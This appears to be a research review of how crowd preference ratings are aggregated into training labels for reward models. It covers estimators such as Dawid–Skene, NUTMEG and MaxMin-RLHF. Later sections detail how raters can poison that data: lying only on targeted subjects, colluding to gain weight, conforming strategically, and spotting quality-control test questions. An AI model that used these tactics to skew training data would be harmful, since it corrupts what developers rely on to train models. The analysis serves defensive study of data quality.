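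Munir and colleagues call it a fallacy to treat people as "noisy sensors" whose differences a statistical model should remove. They argue that majority voting silences minority perspectives, especially on toxicity and safety. One study in their review found that changing the composition of a simulated jury altered 14% of toxicity classifications. Munir and colleagues also describe workers who suppress their own views and guess what the client wants for fear of not being paid. Paying or weighting workers by agreement could therefore hide sincere disagreement before it reaches any model.

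The effect may not show in overall results. Jha ranked six language models by MultiPref's expert labels and again by its crowdworker labels, and the order was the same because the reversals on individual comparisons had largely cancelled out. Reward models train on individual comparisons, so Jha expects them to be more sensitive to the choice of raters, but that experiment has not been done.

Developers could instead remove raters who are inconsistent with themselves, but this isn't necessarily neutral. It would treat all ten raters in the worked example alike, since each would repeat an earlier answer 82% of the time. But in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. This may be partly because someone who rates nearly everything as extremely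 harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filtered the data this way would make the model more cautious, whether or not the remaining raters had better judgement.

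## Can a model tell sincere disagreement from error?

A model can partly separate sincere disagreement from error if the data show who cast each vote and the model allows more than one right answer. Careless raters dissent at random and often contradict themselves, while members of a sincere minority dissent together on particular subjects and give the same answers when asked again. But votes alone can't show whether a group's consistent view is a taste, a prejudice or a shared mistake.

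### What the votes have to show

Suppose five raters, V to Z, judge five comparisons, and the developer calls the majority's choice A each time. The table shows the votes of two possible crowds, in order from V to Z.

| Comparison | Stored label | First crowd | Second crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B A A B A | A A A B B |
| 2 | A | A B A A B | A A A B B |
| 3 | A | B A B A A | A A A B B |
| 4 | A | A B A B A | A A A B B |
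| 5 | A | A A B A B | A A A B B |

Suppose two crowds of five raters each judge five comparisons, and A wins every comparison 3 to 2. The crowds look identical in a dataset that stores only labels or counts, so telling them apart requires a record of how each rater voted. In the first crowd, no two raters dissent together more than once. In the second, raters Y and Z dissent together every time. If two of the five raters dissented at random on each comparison, the chance of the same pair doing so all five times would be 1 in 10,000. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found a similar pattern in a case study, where certain pairs of raters consistently agreed or disagreed with each other.

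Dawid–Skene could explain the second crowd by treating Y and Z as raters who are always wrong. Comparisons on other subjects help test that explanation. If Y and Z agree with the others whenever an output contains a false claim, and oppose them only on length, they probably differ in taste. A split vote alone can't show this. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) points out that both difficulty and subjectivity make answers vary, but that quality-control methods usually account only for difficulty.

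### Asking the same rater again

Repeated comparisons test carelessness more directly. In the earlier example, with seven raters in the majority and three in the minority, a minority rater has an estimated accuracy of 0.58 despite reporting their own preference 90% of the time. A majority rater who made random mistakes 42% of the time would get the same estimate. If both judge each repeated comparison afresh, the minority rater gives the same answer as before 82% of the time and the careless rater 51%. Classing raters as careless if they match fewer than 14 of 20 earlier answers would misclassify about 5% of such minority raters and 7% of such careless ones.

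People who agree with others often also give consistent answers themselves. The anthropologist Boster asked Aguaruna people to name growing manioc plants and later asked them again. Those who agreed most with the group also agreed most with their own earlier answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, accept this as evidence that agreement reflects knowledge. That is reasonable for plant names, because there is a shared answer to know. When tastes differ, however, a careful rater with a minority taste should give consistent answers that often differ from the group's.

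Inconsistent answers can also come from shifting standards. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person labelled the passages of three myths three times, months apart. Passages received three different labels only 0.72 to 0.88 times as often as random scatter would produce, which suggests that a few hard passages did not cause most of the changes. In one myth, 60% of the changed labels matched the label of a neighbouring passage, compared with 25% expected by chance. The person seems to have moved the point where one label gave way to the next. A repeat test could therefore penalise both a rater whose standards shift and one who isn't paying attention.

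Developers can also ask raters whether they still stand by an earlier answer. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had raters review their own labels and those of their peers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after self-review and to 0.69 after peer review. The rise to 0.50 probably reflects real mistakes, because raters rejected their own labels. The rise to 0.69 is harder to interpret, since peers can reject a sincere minority view as easily as an error.

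### Testing for one shared answer

Romney and colleagues developed cultural consensus theory for anthropologists who interview people about their culture without knowing the right answers. The theory assumes that each question has one culturally correct answer. Person i knows it with probability Dᵢ, called competence, and otherwise guesses among the L options:

P(correct) = Dᵢ + (1 − Dᵢ)/L

With two options, a person of accuracy p has competence D = 2p − 1. This model is therefore the one-coin model with D restricted to nonnegative values, and D can be recovered from agreement rates as before. Like Dawid–Skene, it needs each person's answers to many questions. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes that cultural consensus models can't handle a single question.

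The theory also includes a test of whether a shared set of answers exists. The analyst corrects each pair of raters' agreement rate for guessing, enters the rates in a square table, and calculates the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern of agreement each underlying factor explains. If all the raters are trying to report the same answers, one factor should explain most of the pattern, and every rater should have a positive score on it.

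Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions. The largest eigenvalue was 13.95 and the next was 2.71. Competence estimated from agreement correlated 0.93 with competence calculated from the answer key. The inferred answers were right on every question except one about the star of the film *Spartacus*, which most students got wrong.

Romney and colleagues also reanalysed interviews from Guatemala about 27 diseases. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the main factor explained 69% of the variance and the next explained 8%. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold medicine, the two largest factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores on the larger one. Romney and colleagues then looked for a separate culture among the 12 people with positive scores, but again found two factors of similar size. They concluded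 that these people had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold medicine. The lack of a dominant factor therefore doesn't mean that there are two camps.

Passing the test also doesn't rule out a sincere minority. A common rule, used in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), accepts a single culture if the largest eigenvalue is more than three times the second largest. In the seven-and-three example, where the groups differ on 40% of comparisons, the ratio is 2.6 and the rule correctly rejects a single culture. If the groups differed on 20% of comparisons, the ratio would be 5.25 and the rule would accept a single culture. The paper's results show the same limitation. Its panels of four personas, all played by a language model, passed for all 20 countries tested, although in one country the personas split on 32.9% of the moral dilemmas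 they judged.

It matters if data wrongly pass the test, because the theory then gives less weight to people with low competence. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), for example, calculates the consensus as an average weighted by competence. Romney and colleagues warn against using the model for "idiosyncratic preferences" and say preference data need other kinds of models.

### Models with several right answers

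Anders and Batchelder extended cultural consensus theory to several cultures in 2012, for questions with two possible answers. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, did the same for answers on a continuous scale. Each culture has its own set of correct answers, and each person belongs to exactly one culture. Individual error is a separate quantity, so a person can be careful or careless whatever the size of their culture.

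This structure separates the two kinds of disagreement. Under the model, the correlation between two people's answers is the product of three correlations:

(person 1 with their own culture) × (person 2 with their own culture) × (one culture with the other)

In the seven-and-three example, two raters from the same group have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and two from different groups have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. Carelessness weakens a rater's correlation with everyone, while a difference in taste weakens it only with the other group.

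The analyst doesn't need to know who belongs to which culture but must set the number of cultures in advance. Anders and colleagues recommend fitting the model with several different numbers, simulating data from each fit, and choosing the smallest number for which the eigenvalues of the simulated data resemble those of the real data. In a simulation with three cultures of 20 people and 30 questions, the models with one and two cultures failed this check and the model with three passed. The three-culture model assigned all 60 people correctly, and its estimates of individual error correlated at 0.92 with the true values. Anders and colleagues also found that the model could recover cultures with as few as six members if there were 30 questions.

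These simulations followed the model's assumptions. Anders and colleagues also caution that the eigenvalues may not reveal a culture that is small or very similar to another. MultiPref's raters share too few comparisons for either this approach or Crowd-PrefRL's.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) requires each rater's group as an input, so it doesn't need to discover the groups. Its model gives every item one true label per group. Rater j reports their own group's label with probability θⱼ and otherwise answers from a personal habit that doesn't depend on the item. In the seven-and-three example, θ would be 0.8 for all ten raters if their habit was to pick at random, because half of the random answers would also match their preferences. When all three minority raters vote for B, the odds that B is the minority's label are 9³, or 729 to 1, however many majority raters prefer A. The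 model treats a majority rater's vote for B as a mistake.

Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five ratings. As the groups' labels diverged, Dawid–Skene and the other methods that assume one true label per item became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG remained fairly accurate. NUTMEG's estimates of rater competence correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one true label per item. But when raters ignored the item 25% of the time instead of never, NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's labels fell by an average of 4.22%.

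Recovering a smaller group's labels takes more ratings per item. With 10% careless answers and groups that differed on 20% of items, NUTMEG recovered 92% of the minority's labels from five ratings per item when the minority made up 30% of raters. When it made up 10%, the same accuracy required more than 15 ratings per item.

| Minority's share of raters | Ratings per item | Items with no minority rater | Items with exactly one | Items with two or more |
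|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| 20% | 5 | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| 10% | 5 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 10% | 15 | 21% | 34% | 45% |

When only one rater from a minority group judges a comparison, no one else from that group can confirm the answer. Assigning each comparison to several members of each group would be much cheaper than collecting more votes from randomly chosen raters.

Results on real judgements were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset in which people rate text for politeness and offensiveness, and grouped raters by gender, age, race or education. They trained classifiers to predict how each group would label new text. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on majority labels, MACE's labels or the raw votes. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than the others.

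### Models that find groups but keep one standard

Other models look for groups of raters but still score everyone against the same standard. Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, allow the answers to each task to form any number of clusters, which they call schools of thought. They assume that the size of the cluster containing rater i's answer to task k is approximately

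reliabilityᵢ × clarityₖ

Raters whose answers usually fall in large clusters get high reliability scores, and tasks whose answers form a few large clusters get high clarity scores. The developer doesn't have to set the number of clusters, but every rater must complete every task. The answers must also be detailed enough to form meaningful clusters. A single comparison allows only two different answers, so a developer would have to combine many comparisons into one task.

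Tian and Zhu gave nine tasks to 402 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One task asked how many humans were in a picture of 65 small human-shaped drawings. Some people answered zero, presumably because they didn't count drawings as humans. The model ranks those who answered 65 as more reliable because more people gave that answer. The clarity scores also don't separate taste from difficulty. Two tasks about which images were beautiful scored about 12, while a task with a right answer, counting 27 partly hidden apples, scored 10.2.

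The reliability scores are still useful for factual tasks. The ten highest-scoring people counted 26 apples on average, compared with 22.9 for the whole crowd. But a consistent minority will score lower than an equally consistent majority, so the method doesn't fully separate sincere disagreement from error.

In *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing*, Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2014) assume that raters belong to communities with similar confusion matrices. The model can then use votes from the rest of a community to help estimate the confusion matrix of a member with few votes. It infers the communities from the votes and selects the number of communities that best explains the data. However, each item has only one true label, so the communities represent different patterns of error.

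Two of the paper's four datasets record preferences between lists of query suggestions or pages of search results. Raters could choose either side or report no preference, and trained judges supplied the correct answers for some items. For search results, the model placed only 19% of raters in accurate or mostly accurate communities. Another 47% mostly chose a side, and 34% almost always reported no preference. The model treats this lack of preference as bias, although some of those raters may really have been indifferent.

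With all the votes, the community model matched the trained judges on 97.4% of query suggestions and 71.1% of search results, compared with 97.2% and 67.0% for Dawid–Skene. A Bayesian version without communities did slightly better, at 98.7% and 72.0%. The community model was most useful when votes were scarce, leading the next-best method by up to 8.4 percentage points. But if a community's members share a taste, pooling their votes would only reduce their influence sooner.

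*CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) scores raters, items and answer categories together instead of estimating a true label. It aims to keep unclear items from lowering raters' scores and poor raters from lowering items' scores. An item's score is the average agreement between its raters, with more weight on raters who score well. A rater's score combines agreement with other individuals and with the rest of the crowd, with more weight on clear items. A category scores well if raters who share an item tend to choose it together. All scores start at 1, and the method recalculates them until they stop changing. Its final result for each item is the weighted share of raters who chose each answer.

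Under CrowdTruth, dissent on a contested item lowers a rater's quality score less than dissent on a clear one. If seven majority raters and three minority raters report their preferences perfectly and differ on 40% of comparisons, the scores settle at about 0.90 for a majority rater and 0.60 for a minority rater. On a contested comparison, the majority's answer then gets 78% support instead of the unweighted 70%. This distorts the result much less than Dawid–Skene's near-certain label, but CrowdTruth still treats agreement with others as quality. Dumitrache and colleagues give no accuracy figures in their CrowdTruth paper and leave comparisons with similar methods to future work.

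### What a group does and doesn't explain

NUTMEG works only if the chosen groups match the differences in view. Ivey and colleagues cite earlier studies in which demographics explained a lot of the variation in some datasets and little in others. They think the disagreements about offensiveness in POPQUORN had other sources. For example, some raters of any age or race may call an encouraging remark offensive because it contains vulgar language. If the raters in a demographic group don't share a view, the model will treat their sincere differences as carelessness.

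Grouping raters by their votes avoids this problem but creates another, because shared habits also produce groups. Raters who always choose the longer output to save time will vote exactly like people who prefer long answers, and repeating the comparisons won't separate them. To tell them apart, a developer could make a long answer plainly worse, for instance by adding nonsense, and see who still picks it.

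Consistent prejudice is harder to deal with, because people may repeat prejudices as reliably as they repeat tastes. Ivey and colleagues cite research by Sap and colleagues, who found that conservative raters were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. If a developer grouped raters by politics, NUTMEG would record this judgement as the conservative group's true label and give high competence scores to the members who applied it most consistently. That would describe the group's judgement correctly, but whether to train on it is a moral question.

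### Whose reward to train on

Some reward-learning methods keep different preferences separate, much as Crowd-PrefRL did when it inferred separate labels for two groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) learns several reward models. It assigns each rater to the model that makes that rater's votes most probable, refits each model to its own raters and repeats. It has no separate measure of carelessness, so a rater who votes at random still joins a group and weakens that group's reward. If careful raters pick their group's preferred output 90% of the time, adding one random voter to a group of seven careful raters would reduce the fitted score gap from 2.20 to 1.73. In a group of three, the gap would fall to 1.39.

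*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the reward to each person instead. One network summarises a rater's comparisons as a short list of numbers, which the reward model uses when it scores an output. This method doesn't estimate reliability separately either. Random votes contain little information about a rater's taste, so the summary should stay close to that of a typical rater, but the votes still add noise to training. A developer could add a reliability parameter to either method, as the flip model does for a single reward.

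Even with perfect reward models for each group, the developer has to decide how to combine them. Suppose the seven prefer A by a score gap of 2.20 and the three prefer B by the same amount. Weighting the groups by size favours A by 0.88, while weighting them equally produces a tie. If the three were less careful and reported their preference only 80% of the time, their gap would shrink to 1.39, and equal weighting would favour A by 0.41. The minority would lose influence because they were careless, even though the developer meant to treat the groups equally.

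*MaxMin-RLHF* trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. This protects minorities better than averaging does, but it requires comparing scores across groups. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't support that comparison, because adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves every predicted vote unchanged but makes the group look better off. So the developer must choose a common scale, and that choice can determine which group the method protects.

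Training a separate model for each group and letting users choose would avoid combining the rewards. That seems a good solution for differences over length or tone, which mostly affect the person reading the answer. It is less suitable when an answer could harm someone else, such as the target of a threatening message, because then the user's preference is not the only one that matters.

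## How can raters who understand the estimator gain influence?

Under Dawid–Skene, a rater gains influence by agreeing with the other raters and can then use it on the few comparisons that matter to them. Suppose a rater wants a chatbot to speak well of a particular company. Most of the comparisons they judge are about recipes, travel or arithmetic, where they have no reason to lie. The rater can skew the result without knowing the formula or seeing anyone else's votes, as long as they know that the developer gives more weight to people who agree with the rest. Coordinating with other raters makes this easier.

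### Lying only where it matters

Suppose this rater is right 90% of the time and lies on 5% of comparisons by picking the output that seems worse. Scored against the correct answers, the rater's accuracy is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

A rater who lies only about the company keeps 83% of their log-odds weight, which falls from 2.20 to 1.82. Dawid–Skene gives each rater the same error rates on every subject, so this rater's honest answers about recipes raise the weight of their votes about the company. A rater who lied every time would have an accuracy of 0.1 and a weight of −2.20, and the model would count their votes in reverse.

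Two such liars have a combined weight of 3.63, while three honest raters with accuracy 0.75 have 3.30. If the liars oppose the honest raters on a targeted comparison, the false answer wins, although a simple majority vote would have rejected it. A fourth honest rater would raise the honest total to 4.39, enough to outweigh the liars.

The accuracy of 0.86 holds only if the developer has an answer key. Without one, a successful lie becomes the latent label and counts as a correct answer. If these five raters judge every comparison, EM starting from the majority vote converges to estimated accuracies of about 0.90 for the liars and 0.73 for the honest raters. The liars keep almost all the weight they would lose if their answers were checked against a key, and the honest raters lose weight for disagreeing with them.

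A lie can also weaken the training signal without changing which output wins. Suppose three honest raters and one liar judge a comparison, and the honest raters all pick the better output. The lie lowers the posterior label for that output to 81%, from the 99.4% it would be if the liar voted honestly. A developer who trains on posterior labels would then aim for a score gap of 1.48 instead of 5.11.

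The best comparisons for a rater to lie about depend on the reliability model. In the scale model, mistakes on easy comparisons lower a rater's estimated reliability most, so lies about nearly equal outputs lower it little. RE-PO can use data with one vote per comparison, where the only check on a lie is the language model being trained. For a rater with reliability 0.86, RE-PO treats a label as probably wrong only when the language model favours the other output by more than 1.82 in log-odds. Lies should therefore work best on subjects where the language model doesn't yet have a strong preference.

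### Hiding most of a minority's dissent

Raters with sincere minority preferences have a reason to misreport too. In the earlier example of seven majority raters and three minority raters, who differ on 40% of comparisons and slip 10% of the time, a sincere minority rater has a measured accuracy of 0.58. Suppose the three instead vote with the majority on most of these comparisons and dissent only on the 10% of all comparisons that they care about most. Their accuracy becomes

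0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and their weight rises nearly fivefold, from 0.32 to 1.52.

If all ten raters judge every comparison, this strategy gains them almost nothing because the majority still outvotes them, with a combined weight of 15.4 to their 4.5. The strategy works when fewer raters judge each comparison. The table assumes three randomly chosen raters per comparison, and its shares of wins ignore slips.

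| | Sincere voting | Dissent on 10% only |
|---|---|---|
| Combined weight of two minority raters | 0.65 | 3.03 |
| Weight of one majority rater | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Share of the most important comparisons that the minority wins | under 1% | 18% |
| Share of all comparisons that the minority wins against the majority's preference | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The minority wins the most important contested comparisons as often as it would if every vote counted equally. It gives up very little, because it would have lost nearly all the others anyway.

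The data becomes less accurate because the minority's votes now record the majority's preference on 30% of comparisons. On those comparisons, a vote that should have been 7 to 3 becomes 10 to 0. If a developer later used the minority's votes to train a separate reward model for them, it would learn the wrong preference on three quarters of the comparisons where the groups actually differ.

Conformity also hides the minority from the cultural consensus test described earlier. When raters vote sincerely, the eigenvalue ratio is 2.6, below the test's threshold of 3, so the test correctly rejects a single culture. Strategic conformity raises the ratio to 11.1, and the test then accepts a single culture.

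The minority needs to predict the majority's choices, but not perfectly. If they predict correctly on 80% of the comparisons where they mean to conform, their accuracy is 0.77 and their weight is still almost four times what it would be if they answered sincerely. Munir and colleagues describe raters who already do something similar to protect their pay. A rater can end up using this strategy without knowing anything about Dawid–Skene.

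### Copying each other's answers

Colluding raters can gain influence even if their accuracy is no better than chance. Suppose seven honest raters with accuracy 0.75 judge every comparison. A few colluders join them and always pick the output that is more favorable to the company, which is the better output half the time. The table shows the estimates one-coin EM converges to when it starts from the majority vote.

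| | 3 colluders, 7 honest | 4 colluders, 7 honest |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders' estimated accuracy | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Honest raters' estimated accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Correct labels, Dawid–Skene | 93% | 50% |
| Correct labels, majority vote | 80% | 72% |

With three colluders, Dawid–Skene estimates that their votes carry no information, gives them no weight and recovers the labels that the honest raters would have produced alone. With four, it estimates that the colluders are always right and the honest raters are guessing, and its labels are much worse than those from a simple majority.

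The first round of EM explains the change. With three colluders, each matches the majority vote 70% of the time, slightly less than the 71% for an honest rater, and later rounds reduce the colluders' weight. With four, each colluder matches it 78% of the time and each honest rater only 68%, because the colluders always vote the same way and therefore often decide the majority, and later rounds increase their advantage.

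Four colluders among eleven raters is 36%, so colluders don't need to be a majority. But in the TriTrust-PBRL experiments, consistent adversaries took control only when they outnumbered the reliable raters. Raters' errors in those experiments were independent given the reward. Here, the colluders give identical answers, while honest raters often contradict one another.

Running EM from several starting points and keeping the most likely solution would help the colluders. With only two colluders and seven honest raters, the solution in which the colluders are always right has a higher likelihood than the true one. Over 100 comparisons, it makes the votes more than a trillion times as probable. This is because the model assumes that raters err independently, which makes two raters who never disagree extremely improbable unless both are perfect. EM avoids this solution only because it starts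 from the majority vote, which is close to the true one.

Recruiting more raters doesn't help if the colluders' share stays the same. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) study equally accurate experts facing adversaries who know the truth, see everyone's reports and coordinate. They measure how much worse the best possible aggregation rule does than an ideal rule that knows how the honest experts' signals are related. When adversaries are a small enough share of the group, this loss in the worst case depends on their share and not on the number of experts. Guo and Kong consider a single question with no record of past answers, so their result doesn't cover raters who build up a reputation and then exploit it.

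### Published attacks on the estimators

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) attacked Dawid–Skene itself in *Attack under Disguise*. Their attackers choose votes to maximise the number of labels they change plus their own estimated accuracy under the model. To find these votes, the attack runs EM on the current set of votes, adjusts the attackers' votes in the direction that raises this total, and repeats. The attackers end up agreeing with honest raters on items whose labels they can't change and lying on the rest. In the main tests, they know the estimator and every honest rater's answers.

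Miao and colleagues added simulated attackers to three sets of real human judgements. In the first set, people judged whether a smile shows real enjoyment; in the second, whether two product descriptions refer to the same product; and in the third, whether a tweet about a company is positive.

| Task | Items | Honest raters | Votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 2,134 | 64 | 8.3 |
| Products | 8,315 | 176 | 3 |
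| Tweets | 1,000 | 85 | 20 |

When attackers made up 27% of raters, they changed nearly half of the smile labels. Two attackers who each judged 250 smiles changed more than 10% of the labels, using 500 votes in total to change over 213 items. Attackers who answered at random or always contradicted the expected label had very little effect. The model estimated high accuracies for the disguised attackers compared with honest raters. On the tweets, however, the attack never changed more than about 2% of labels.

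The smile result probably overstates the damage. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that a count of changed labels includes labels that the attack corrected. They instead measured accuracy against the correct answers on the product and tweet data.

Their experiments are also closer to the case of the rater with a cause, because some of the attackers lied only about a chosen subset of items and answered the rest correctly. Dawid–Skene was among the most robust methods against raters who lied about everything, but among the most vulnerable to these selective liars. Adding more selective liars tended to lower accuracy on the targeted items but raise overall accuracy, because their correct answers on other items helped. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would think the data had improved.

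Selective liars did less well when the share they targeted grew large, because Dawid–Skene began to identify them and its accuracy recovered. Attackers who wanted to do general damage also did best with a moderate amount of honesty, since too little exposed them and too much helped the developer. The best amount varied between methods and datasets, so an attacker would have trouble finding it in advance.

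Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked two related estimators for numerical answers. One, CRH, averages the raters' numbers, giving more weight to raters whose numbers are usually close to that average. In one test, 38 people had rated the emotion in 700 short texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. Fang and colleagues added enough attackers to make up about 10% of raters and chose 60 texts as targets. Each target received one false rating alongside the ten honest ones.

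The paper reports the resulting error as an average squared distance of 93.69, so the typical change was about 10 points out of a possible 200. That is a lot for one false rating among eleven, especially since the attackers stayed within the range of the honest ratings to avoid looking like outliers. In a test with 20% attackers, the attackers ended up with higher weights than the honest raters. These results are more relevant to datasets that collect scores, such as PRISM, than to those that collect comparisons.

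### What the rater has to know

A rater who lies selectively needs to recognise which comparisons to lie about, which is easy if the prompt mentions the company. Detailed knowledge of the estimator seems less important. Tahmasebian and colleagues found that when there were few attackers with specific targets, lying about the targets and answering everything else correctly did more damage than votes optimised with full knowledge of the estimator and everyone's answers.

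Keeping the estimator secret may not help much. In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (2023), Chen, Yang and colleagues designed attacks against one method and tested them on others. They measured the share of correct labels that became wrong when five attackers each judged half of the items.

| Task | Designed for Dawid–Skene, used on majority vote | Designed for majority vote, used on Dawid–Skene |
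|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 22% | 0% |
| Textual entailment | 19% | 0.4% |
| Tweets | 9% | 0% |
| Products | 47% | 6% |

An attacker who doesn't know the method can therefore prepare for Dawid–Skene and still do well if the developer counts votes equally. The exact percentages should be read with caution, though. On the order-of-events task, the attack on Dawid–Skene changed 27% of correct labels in this test but only a few percent in the paper's main test, where the same number of attackers each judged up to 40% of the items. The small increase in votes in this test doesn't obviously explain such a large difference.

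Knowing the other raters' votes matters much more when the aim is to change as many labels as possible. Chen and colleagues' method changed fewer than 2% of correct labels on every task when attackers could see the honest votes on only 30% of items and kept to those items. This test targeted a different method, a weighted majority vote. Miao and colleagues also found that their attack became stronger as attackers saw more votes. Raters of chatbot outputs normally work without seeing one another's answers, so this kind of attack would be difficult for them unless someone leaked the data.

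The number of raters per comparison affects each strategy differently. Twenty votes protected the tweet labels well, but preference datasets rarely have so many. In MultiPref, any two raters share few comparisons, so two selective liars could seldom vote together on a target unless they could choose their own comparisons, as Chen and colleagues' attackers do. With one vote per comparison, a liar doesn't need an accomplice, but gains nothing by conforming because there is no agreement to measure.

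Some systems stop collecting votes once confidence in an answer is high enough, which can help liars who vote early. *Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) weights raters by their past agreement with the consensus and requests more votes if confidence is below a threshold, often 0.9. Two selective liars with accuracy 0.86 who agree on an answer would bring the confidence to 97%. If they happened to vote first, the system would stop collecting votes, and the three honest raters who could have objected would never see the comparison.

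Disclosing the weights would help a selective liar decide how many lies to risk. A rater who sees their weight fall after a batch of false votes can answer honestly until it recovers. A minority rater could use the same information to learn how often they can dissent without losing too much weight. Without it, both would have to guess, although the arithmetic above suggests that they would lose little by guessing cautiously.

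### Recognising test questions

Developers often check their raters by mixing in questions with known answers. A rater who can recognise these questions can answer them carefully and lie or guess on the rest. If the developer estimates reliability from the test questions alone, a rater who gets 90% of them right has a measured accuracy of 0.9, however often they lie elsewhere.

*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) shows how a group of raters could find the test questions without knowing their answers. Writing test questions is expensive, so developers reuse a small set of them. Each rater installs a browser add-on that sends a coded fingerprint of every question to a shared server. The server counts how often each fingerprint appears, and the questions that appear unusually often are probably tests.

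In an example from Checco and colleagues, a job has 2,000 ordinary questions, each shown to three raters, and 100 test questions. A rater answers ten test questions in an opening quiz and then sees one on each ten-question page. After 50 raters have completed the quiz and one page, the average test question has appeared 5.5 times. Checco and colleagues put the group's chance of recognising a test question by then at over 99.9%. This seems too high, because nearly a fifth of the test questions would have appeared no more than three times. The group would clearly recognise most of them, though.

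Checco and colleagues also simulated the add-on using the logs of two real jobs in which people had classified political sentences. The simulated raters answered carefully only when the add-on flagged a question. In the larger job, with 76,183 judgements, they spent half as much time per page. Their accuracy on test questions fell by about 4% but stayed above the 70% that the platform required. All raters took part in these simulations. If only 10% had done so, the time saved would have been negligible, because the server would have received too few questions.

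Real people behaved better than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues gave a version of the add-on to raters in an experiment with 244 participants, who had to say whether product reviews mentioned a problem with size or fit. When the add-on flagged every test question correctly, people spent more time on those questions but didn't neglect the others. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% without the add-on. When it missed some test questions, they behaved like people who didn't have it. Participants knew that the person running the job had supplied the tool, which may have discouraged cheating, and they had nothing to gain from a false label. Checco and colleagues leave open whether raters would adopt the tool on their own, but note that many already share information about jobs on web forums.

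### What happens in real preference data

There is good evidence of dishonest work in AI training, but it concerns pay rather than influence. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of spam to a Scale AI programme that trained Google's systems, according to internal documents obtained by Inc and described by Futurism. The spam included gibberish, false information and text written by GPT, and many of these contributors still got paid. Raters like these have no reason to hide from a reliability estimator, and Dawid–Skene should handle them fairly well if they err independently. But if many of them paste answers from the same language model, they will resemble colluders.

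Collusion would be easier for someone who controlled several accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts on AI-training platforms, where pay depends heavily on the contractor's country. The buyers presumably want better pay, but one person could use the same market to get the four identities in the example above.

The attack studies by Miao, Tahmasebian, Fang, Chen and their colleagues added simulated votes to existing or artificial datasets and measured the damage to the inferred answers. None of them used comparisons of chatbot outputs or trained a reward model on those answers. A few false labels about one company, among thousands of other comparisons, might have little effect on a reward model, or they might have a large effect because little else in the data covers that subject.

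Tests of robustness in reward learning have mostly used less capable adversaries. Those in Shejole and colleagues' tests always give the wrong answer, and the part-time adversary in Hosseini and colleagues' tests chooses at random when to lie. A more informative experiment would add a few raters who lie about only one subject to a dataset such as MultiPref, train one model with reliability weights and another with equal weights, and compare the models' answers on that subject.

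## What limits manipulation, and at what cost?

A developer can use estimates that are harder to manipulate, or set rules that make honest answers the best strategy for raters. Most of these remedies need an honest majority or evidence other than the votes. Many also reduce the influence of honest raters who disagree with the majority.

### Test questions, weight caps and random assignment

Known-answer questions measure each rater without relying on the others, so they can work even when most raters are dishonest. They are less effective against the selective liar described earlier, who lies only about one company and is 86% accurate overall, compared with 90% for an honest rater. Telling the two apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction takes about 700 test questions, but the average MultiPref rater gave only about 184 answers. If the questions all concern the company, five are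 enough. An honest rater gets at least three of the five right more than 99% of the time, and the liar does so less than 1% of the time. Developers should therefore concentrate their tests on subjects that someone might want to distort, if they can guess which.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, point out that known-answer questions don't suit tasks with several equally good answers. A dissenter will pass a test about a planted arithmetic mistake but may fail a test about tone without being wrong, because the only answer key for tone is the developer's taste.

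A cap on weights limits what a rater can gain by building up a good record. In the earlier example, two selective liars with weights of 1.82 each outvoted three honest raters with weights of 1.10. A cap of 1.5 reduces the liars' total to 3.00, less than the honest raters' 3.30. But the cap also applies to raters who deserve high weights. If two honest raters with accuracy 0.9 disagree with three whose accuracy is 0.75, the two are right three times out of four, but the cap lets the three outvote them. The cap also does little for dissenters, raising the minority's share of the weight only from 6% to 8% when seven raters are in the majority and three in the minority.

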